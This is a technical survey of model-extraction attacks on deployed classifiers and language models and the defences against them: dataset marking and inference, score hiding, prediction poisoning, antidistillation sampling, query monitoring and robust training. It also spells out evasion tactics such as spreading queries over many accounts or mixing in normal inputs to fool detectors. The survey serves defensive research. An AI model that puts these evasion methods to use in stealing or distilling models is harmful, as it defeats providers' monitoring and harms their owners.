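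On ImageNet, Sablayrolles and colleagues detected the mark at a false-alarm probability below 1 in 10,000 when only 1% of the training images carried it. That probability applies to a single test, so a publisher who examined 10,000 unrelated models at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 could expect about one false alarm. The cosine test also requires the suspect model's weights, which online services don't normally share. With queries alone, the publisher can use a weaker test that compares the model's loss on marked and unmarked versions of the same images.

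A positive result shows that somebody trained on the marked release, but not that they copied the deployed model. If the licence allows training, they did nothing wrong by training on the data. The mark is useful when the terms forbid some uses, such as building a commercial product.

### Dataset inference

In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) look for traces that unmarked training data leaves in a model. Training tends to push the borders between classes away from the training examples, and they argue that a copy of the model inherits some of this extra distance.

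The owner measures how far an input has to move before the suspect model changes its answer. They can follow gradients if they have the model's weights, or take random steps until the label changes if they can only query it. They do this for some of their own training examples and for examples their model never saw, then convert the distances into scores and compare the two groups' averages.

With $n$ examples in each group and a standard deviation of $s$ in both, the test statistic is

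$$t = \frac{\bar c_{\text{train}} - \bar c_{\text{new}}}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

If the averages differ by half a standard deviation and $n = 50$, then $t = 2.5$, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time. Maini and colleagues report that, in tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet, owners could claim theft with more than 99% confidence while revealing only 50 training examples.

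In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that dataset inference can falsely accuse developers who trained their models independently on data from the same source, even if the two training sets share no examples. Their experiments with query access confirmed this, producing false accusations with high confidence. The test's calculation assumes that only a stolen model would show the difference, so a probability of 1% from the test does not mean a 1% risk of accusing an innocent developer.

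They also found that a thief can escape detection through robust training, which changes the distances to the class borders. The query version of the test missed a model trained this way, even though it was trained directly on the stolen dataset. Robust training also makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Proving copying when the data are public

Dataset inference assumes that the owner's training data are private. If the owner has published them, an honest developer who trains a model on them will also push its class borders away from those examples.

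| Suspect model | Trace of the released data? | Copied from the deployed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the release with its published labels | Yes | No |
| Trained on the deployed model's answers to released inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Trained on the deployed model's answers to other inputs | Perhaps, but weaker | Yes |
| Trained on unrelated data and labels | It should have none | No |

The first row includes both the honest researcher and the attacker who builds a substitute without queries. Both may have done exactly the same training, so no test on the finished model can distinguish them.

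An invented example shows how much evidence the owner loses. Suppose 10% of suspect models are copies and the test flags 99% of copies. If the data are private and the test flags 1% of independent models, a flagged model has a 92% chance of being a copy:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = 0.92$$

If the independent developers all trained on the public release and the test flags 95% of them, the chance is only 10.4%. The owner learns almost nothing from the test, although the test statistic may be just as large.

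Keeping some training examples out of the release would help, since honest users couldn't have trained on them. The owner would run the test only on these private examples. Each accusation would use up some of them, because the accused needs to see them. But the private examples would normally come from the same source as the published ones, and Szyller and colleagues found false positives in that situation.

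The owner could also train the deployed model on a marked copy of the data and publish the unmarked version. Independent models trained on the release would then not learn the mark. The mark would prove copying only if the substitute learned it from the deployed model's answers, even when the attacker queried that model with unmarked images.

Shared mistakes are another kind of evidence, but models trained on the same public data also share mistakes. In Jagielski and colleagues' test with all of ImageNet, a substitute trained on the published labels agreed with the deployed model almost as often as one trained on that model's scores. High agreement alone would therefore show very little. The owner would need to train several control models on the released data, with different architectures and random starts, and show that the suspect agrees with the deployed model more often than any of them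 does. A difference as small as the one in that test could easily be lost in the variation between the controls, and the owner would then have to rely on records of the suspect's queries.

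## Defences in the deployed model and its interface

A model's owner can't change a dataset that people have already downloaded, but can still change the deployed model and what it returns. Altering the model's answers or monitoring for suspicious queries can hinder extraction. Neither affects an attacker who trains a substitute on the published labels and sends the deployed model only finished adversarial examples. To defend against that attacker, the owner has to make the model itself more robust to adversarial examples.

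### Rounding or hiding the scores

An interface that rounds scores to one decimal place returns 0.8 for both 0.76 and 0.84. One that returns only the top label hides the scores from everyone, including honest users such as a publisher who uses them to pick out doubtful comments for a human moderator.

Test results differ on how much hiding the model's scores hinders Knockoff Nets, the attack that queries a model with unrelated real images. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) found that hiding the scores lowered the substitute's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by up to 23.4 points on 200 bird species. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) and *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* report larger losses. The table gives the substitute's accuracy.

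| Deployed model's task | Source | With scores | Top label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sadeghzadeh and colleagues | 78.9% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sadeghzadeh and colleagues | 60.4% | 32.9% |
| 5 grades of eye disease | *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| 43 traffic signs | *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* | 92.4% | 91.6% |
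| 200 bird species | *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| 256 kinds of object | *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* | 68.5% | 41.9% |

The loss is usually larger with more classes, because a single label then omits more of the information in the scores, though traffic signs are an exception. On CIFAR-10 the loss ranges from 0.2 to 17.5 points, and differences in the networks and query images may explain some of this range. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* describes its own CIFAR-10 loss as low or zero, which its figures contradict.

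Withholding the model's scores hinders an attacker less if the released dataset is labelled, because the scores added little to the published labels in Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet test.

### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy and colleagues change the scores so that they mislead a substitute trained on them. Let $y$ be the true scores and $\tilde y$ the ones the owner returns. Each row of the matrix $G$ holds the gradient of $\ln g_{\theta,k}(x)$, the log of the substitute's score for class $k$, with respect to the substitute's weights. When the attacker trains on $y$, the weights move in the direction $G^\top y$. The owner looks for scores that turn this direction as far as possible:

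$$\max_{\tilde y}\; \left\lVert \frac{G^\top \tilde y}{\lVert G^\top \tilde y\rVert} - \frac{G^\top y}{\lVert G^\top y\rVert} \right\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert \tilde y - y\rVert_1 \le \varepsilon$$

The expression equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the sum of the changes to all the scores, and the changed scores must still be valid probabilities.

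The owner doesn't have the attacker's substitute, so they compute $G$ on a stand-in network. An untrained network with random weights worked best. To find $\tilde y$, the owner tries putting all the probability on each class in turn, picks the class that changes the direction most, and moves the true scores towards it until the change reaches the limit. A variant considers only changes that keep the top label.

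Suppose the comment filter scores a comment 0.60 for "insult", 0.30 for "threat" and 0.10 for "acceptable". The owner wants to keep "insult" on top and allows a total change of 0.40. If the stand-in gives each class 1/3, training moves its three raw scores in proportion to the returned scores minus 1/3. The target that turns this movement furthest from the direction set by the true scores, while keeping "insult" at least tied for first, is $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. Moving the true scores halfway to that target gives $(0.55, 0.15, 0.30)$, which uses the full allowance because $0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40$.

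| What the substitute trains on | Insult | Threat | Acceptable | Direction of training | Angle from true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.27, −0.03, −0.23) | 0° |
| Poisoned scores | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | (0.22, −0.18, −0.03) | 45° |
| Top label only | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | 23° |

A user who reads only the label notices no change, but a moderator who reviews every comment with a threat score above 0.20 would miss this comment. The attacker does better by discarding the scores, because training on the label alone turns the direction by only 23°.

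Orekondy and colleagues tested a defence on six image classifiers against four attacks, each using 50,000 queries. On MNIST, the defence reduced the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets substitute from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the deployed model lost less than one point. On bird species, the substitute's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the deployed model lost two points. But one variant of the defence leaves the model's top labels unchanged, and on CIFAR-10, attackers who trained only on those labels recovered up to all of the accuracy they had reached without the defence.

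The version that may change the top label was more effective and still lowered these attackers' scores by 9 points. Sending each image several times, cropping it or using another architecture also failed to defeat it. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) likewise distinguishes between changes that keep the top label, which fail against attackers who use only labels, and stronger changes, which make the model less accurate for honest users.

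The defence slows the attacker's training more than it misdirects it. On CIFAR-10, with the deployed model kept within 10% of its original accuracy, the defence turned the attacker's training steps by an average of 24.9°, even though the researchers computed the changes with the attacker's exact weights. The cosine of 24.9° is 0.91, so a small step still makes about 91% of the progress of an undisturbed one. The average angle exceeded 90°, which makes training counterproductive, only when the researchers allowed the largest possible change.

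### Wrong answers to unusual queries

Prediction poisoning alters the answers every user receives. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, change only the answers to queries that don't resemble the training data. Their defence places a query in this group if the model's highest score falls below a threshold. The owner also trains the model to give low scores to unrelated images.

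A second model supplies the wrong answers. It is trained to minimise $-\ln(1-\hat f_y(x))$, where $\hat f_y(x)$ is its score for the correct class $y$, so it learns to give that class a low score. As the real model's highest score falls, the interface shifts gradually from the real model's answer to the second model's. The wrong answers are unrelated to the true ones, whereas poisoned scores still contain some information about the true ones.

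Kariyappa and Qureshi report that the defence lowered substitutes' accuracy by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. On a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, the substitute reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. The deployed model's accuracy was about 91% in both cases. The defence less than doubles the computation per query, while prediction poisoning takes orders of magnitude more because it needs several gradient calculations for each answer.

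Honest users may lose little accuracy. Suppose 5% of ordinary comments fall below the threshold, and the filter would have been right about 55% of them. If it gives the opposite answer each time, it is right about 45%, and overall accuracy falls by $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ percentage points. The loss falls mainly on people whose comments the filter already handles badly, such as those who write in an uncommon dialect.

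Stronger defences also reduce the model's accuracy more. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which tests an attack that uses only labels, reports that a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 91.56% with no defence to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14% at three increasing strengths of adaptive misinformation. In some products, even a low rate of deliberate errors may be unacceptable, and *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* gives malware detection as an example.

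The defence assumes that the attacker lacks data like the owner's. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that someone with a labelled dataset from the same source could simply train on it. Released inputs would also pass the test if the attacker sent them as queries, particularly inputs the model has memorised, since it often gives these a score close to 1. The attacker can also use the published labels to drop any query whose answer contradicts its label, though this discards some of the deployed model's genuine mistakes.

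### Poisoned text from language models

For language models, researchers proposed antidistillation sampling in 2025. It changes which token the model picks, so that a substitute trained on the resulting text learns less. If the model gives a token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, the provider instead samples it with probability proportional to

$$p(v)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(v)}$$

Here $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much worse a stand-in student model would perform after a training step on token $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the answer continues with "rude" (probability 0.6), "unkind" (0.3) or "fine" (0.1), and $\lambda\Delta$ is 1 for "unkind" and 0 for the others. The probabilities become 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07, so the model now writes "unkind" most often. A user would hardly mind that substitution, but a larger $\lambda$ makes the model more often choose words that were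 less probable before the adjustment. In a mathematical derivation, one badly chosen token can spoil the result.

As with prediction poisoning, the provider has to guess what the attacker's model is like. The method also can't alter conversations that people saved before the provider switched it on, or reasoning traces from other models whose owners permit distillation. Withholding the traces, as many providers now do, keeps more information from attackers but also from honest users.

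### Monitoring accounts

A model's owner can leave its answers unchanged and look for accounts whose queries suggest extraction. *PRADA* (2018) was an early extraction detector for deep networks. As Sadeghzadeh and colleagues describe it, PRADA measures the distance between each new query and the nearest earlier query from the same account. For an honest user, these distances should follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes each image from an earlier one, as Papernot and colleagues did, produces distances that don't fit the curve, and a statistical test flags the account.

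Sadeghzadeh and colleagues propose HODA, which uses the difficulty of the queries instead. The owner saves copies of the model at several points in training and runs each input through all of them. The later the label stops changing, the more difficult the input. A clear photograph of a ship may get its final label from the earliest copy, while the label of a blurred one may change until late in training. Ordinary users send many more easy inputs than attackers who lack suitable data.

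HODA counts how many of each account's queries fall at each level of difficulty and compares these counts with the usual pattern for normal inputs. It measures the distance between the two as 1 minus their correlation, and treats an account as suspicious if its distance is greater than that of any of 40,000 random samples of normal inputs. The table shows detection rates for a CIFAR-10 model.

| Detector | Queries per account | Altered images (Papernot and colleagues' method) | Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-100 | Knockoff Nets with TinyImageNet |
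|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| HODA, 5 copies | 100 | 100% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| HODA, 11 copies | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PRADA doesn't detect Knockoff Nets because the attack's queries are unrelated photographs, which don't lie unusually close together. PRADA also has to store each account's queries, whereas HODA stores only 5 or 11 counts per account. HODA's main drawback is that every query needs 5 or 11 predictions instead of one, though the copies of the model can run in parallel.

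HODA with 11 copies wrongly flagged about 0.02% of honest accounts. On a service with a million users, that is about 200 people, who could easily outnumber the attackers. The real rate may be higher, because the simulated users sent images drawn at random from the test set. A real customer might send only night-time photographs, which could all be difficult to classify.

An attacker who knows about HODA can mix in normal inputs. If these make up 90% of an account's queries, the attack needs ten times as many queries in total. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 normal images to mix in and could still detect most attacks by watching each account for longer. The exception was Knockoff Nets against the CIFAR-10 model with 90% normal inputs. An attacker with the full released dataset doesn't need to mix, since every query can be a normal input.

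### A detector for unusual inputs

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* examines how dangerous the Knockoff Nets attack is in practice and whether a model's owner can detect it. The researchers built five deployed models from a pre-trained network and attacked them with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, starting each substitute from the same kind of network. They then trained a detector to separate the owner's training images from other ImageNet images. The detector checks each query separately, so spreading queries over many accounts does not help an attacker evade it.

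| Deployed model's task | Deployed model's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Attack queries detected | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 74.6% | 72.2% | 63% | 44% |
| 200 bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 93% | 7% |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 71.1% | 53.5% | 99% | 1% |
| 43 traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 96% | 4% |

The detector works well for specialised tasks but poorly for a general classifier, whose ordinary inputs look like ImageNet images. Even a 4% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance if the service refused the wrongly flagged queries.

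Sadeghzadeh and colleagues object that the owner can't realistically train the detector on the attacker's own source of images. The objection has some merit, but detection rates were almost the same when the attacker used OpenImages, a different public collection. A collection less similar to ImageNet would be a harder test.

The attack was weaker under less favourable conditions. When the deployed model was a small network trained from scratch, the substitute reached about 60% of its accuracy on traffic signs and 73% on CIFAR-10, down from 97% and 93%. Substitutes also did badly when the queries lacked variety, and those trained on other models' answers to photographs of retinas were only 3.9% to 41.9% accurate.

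The study nevertheless concludes that a realistic attacker can extract complex models undetected, because such an attacker would know the model's task and collect suitable inputs. If the training set is public, the attacker can take those inputs directly from it.

### Why released data defeat detection

Let $P$ be the distribution of honest queries and $Q$ that of the attacker's. Whatever set $A$ of inputs a detector flags,

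$$Q(A) - P(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set. If the attacker's queries come from the same distribution as everyone else's, the distance is zero. A detector that flags 4% of honest queries then flags 4% of the attacker's, and no better design can change this.

Monitoring all of an account's queries helps only if attackers' queries differ in distribution from those of legitimate users. For $n$ independent queries, the total variation distance between the two joint distributions is at most $n \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. If a single query gives the detector an advantage of at most 1 percentage point, 50 queries might give it up to 50 points. But an attacker who spreads 5,000 queries evenly over 1,000 accounts sends only five from each, which limits the advantage to 5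 points per account.

Real campaigns have varied in how many queries they send per account. Anthropic's February 2026 figures work out to an average of more than 600 exchanges per account, enough for a detector like HODA to build up a pattern. OpenAI's July case involved only about four requests per user, and with so few, the model's owner has to link the accounts first, for example by network address.

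Pricing can discourage attackers from using many accounts. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* considers charging each customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries, but notes that this would exclude honest users who can't afford it. Query limits slow the attack but don't prevent it, and they do little against an attacker who needs few queries because they already have the deployed model's training inputs.

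An owner who published the inputs can compare incoming queries with the release and notice an account that sends thousands of exact copies. None of the three detectors uses this check. An attacker could avoid exact matches by resaving the images or adding a typing error to each comment, and a researcher evaluating the service might also send exact copies.

### Robust training and ensembles

Robust training, which papers also call adversarial training, protects the model regardless of how the attacker built the substitute. At each step, the owner finds the worst permitted change to each training input and trains the model on the result:

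$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

For logistic regression, the worst-case change to the input can be calculated exactly. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, the loss depends on the margin $y(w\cdot x+\beta)$. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by up to $\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$. With weights of 3 and 4 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the margin falls by up to 0.7. Robust training therefore keeps a large weight only if it improves classification more than it helps the attacker. Smaller weights also make the loss gradient smaller, which is one of the factors Demontis and colleagues use to explain why attacks transfer between models.

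Robust training also protected the deep networks in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, though less well when the attacker's substitute was robustly trained too. Input changes larger than those used in training can still fool the model.

Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, note that robust training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. An owner who uses ten steps of projected gradient descent to perturb each training input computes about ten extra gradients per training step.

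Ensembles combine several models, so that an adversarial example has to mislead most of them. Models trained separately on the same data share too many weaknesses for this to help much. Newer methods train the members together and penalise attacks that transfer between them. Ding and colleagues reported that with one such method, DVERGE, attacks still transferred between the members of a five-model ensemble 79% of the time. When they trained eight models with another method, TRS, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took more than 100 minutes, compared with 35 seconds for an ordinary model.

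### Replaceable versions of a model

Ding and colleagues consider a different threat, in which an attacker steals the deployed model's weights and the owner notices. The owner then wants a replacement that resists adversarial examples made on the stolen version, but does not want to collect new training data. Changing only the random starting weights does not make the replacement resistant enough.

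Their method gives each version some extra, secret training data:

1. For each class to be protected, the owner picks a point in the model's feature space, away from the real examples.
2. They take artificial images from a generator and alter them until their features lie close to that point.
3. They label these images with the protected class, add them to the real data and train a new model from scratch.

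The extra images push the border of the protected class in a direction unique to that version. On the news site, the protected class would be "acceptable", since most attackers want their comments labelled that way.

The researchers trained 50 candidates for each of three tasks and selected eight. For each selection, they attacked all the versions chosen so far and picked the candidate on which the fewest of the resulting adversarial examples worked. The last column of the table gives the average success of attacks that were made on one version and then used against a later one.

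| Task | Ordinary model's accuracy | Average accuracy of the candidates | Success from one earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% |
| 1,283 faces | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% |

An attacker who has stolen several versions of the model can look for changes to an input that mislead all of them. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 75.2% of the time against the eighth version. A filter for adversarial examples made on the earlier versions reduced the rate to 22.5%. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method on ImageNet because training so many candidates takes a lot of computation. They also acknowledge that stronger combined attacks may exist.

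### A substitute that contains no stolen version

Ding and colleagues did not test substitutes that an attacker trains independently on public data. Their mathematical example suggests that the protection may not extend to such substitutes. It uses two linear classifiers in a plane, whose decision boundaries slope in opposite directions so that no attack on one version works on the other.

A plain substitute, trained without the secret data, would have a straight border between the two classes. With the paper's numbers, the points it wrongly assigns to the protected class form a strip with an area of 6. The first version also misclassifies about 2.97 of that area, so 49% of the attacks on the plain substitute would transfer. The second version is a mirror image, so the result is the same. Two versions can therefore resist each other's attacks completely and still be vulnerable to attacks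 built on a model that resembles neither.

Deep networks may behave differently. The secret data could give a new version of the model weaknesses that the public data don't produce, but it still has to learn the public patterns, including the fragile ones. The attacker could also train several versions using the published method, then look for input changes that mislead all of them.

The protection is more likely to extend to attacks that use a substitute trained on the deployed version's answers. Such a substitute follows that version's decision boundaries, somewhat as stolen weights do, and would become outdated when the owner deploys the next version. Since extraction can go unnoticed, the owner would have to replace versions on a schedule instead of waiting to detect a theft.

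The owner can test the remaining case before deployment by training plain substitutes on the released data, treating them as versions that have already leaked, and including them when choosing each new version.

### Costs and counterattacks

Only the last three defences in this table act on a substitute trained without queries.

| Defence | Route it hinders | Cost | Best known counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
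| Rounding or hiding scores | Extraction | Users lose the scores | Train on top labels, or on published labels |
| Prediction poisoning | Extraction | Distorted scores, slower answers, some errors | Discard the scores and keep the top label |
| Adaptive misinformation | Extraction with unusual queries | Wrong answers to unusual honest queries | Query with released or similar inputs |
| Antidistillation sampling | Training on a language model's text | Poorer answers at higher strength | Use text from before the change or from other models |
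| PRADA | Extraction with images altered step by step | Storage of each account's queries | Query with unrelated real images |
| HODA | Extraction with unusual queries | 5 or 11 predictions per query | Query with released inputs, or use many accounts |
| Detector for unusual inputs | Extraction with unusual queries | 1% to 44% of honest queries flagged | Query with released or similar inputs |
| Robust training | Transfer from any substitute | Longer training, lower accuracy | Use a robustly trained substitute or larger changes |
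| Ensembles | Transfer from any substitute | Very long training for larger ensembles | Ordinary transfer, which often still works |
| Replaceable versions | Transfer from stolen versions; untested for other substitutes | Training dozens of candidates | Combine attacks on all earlier versions |
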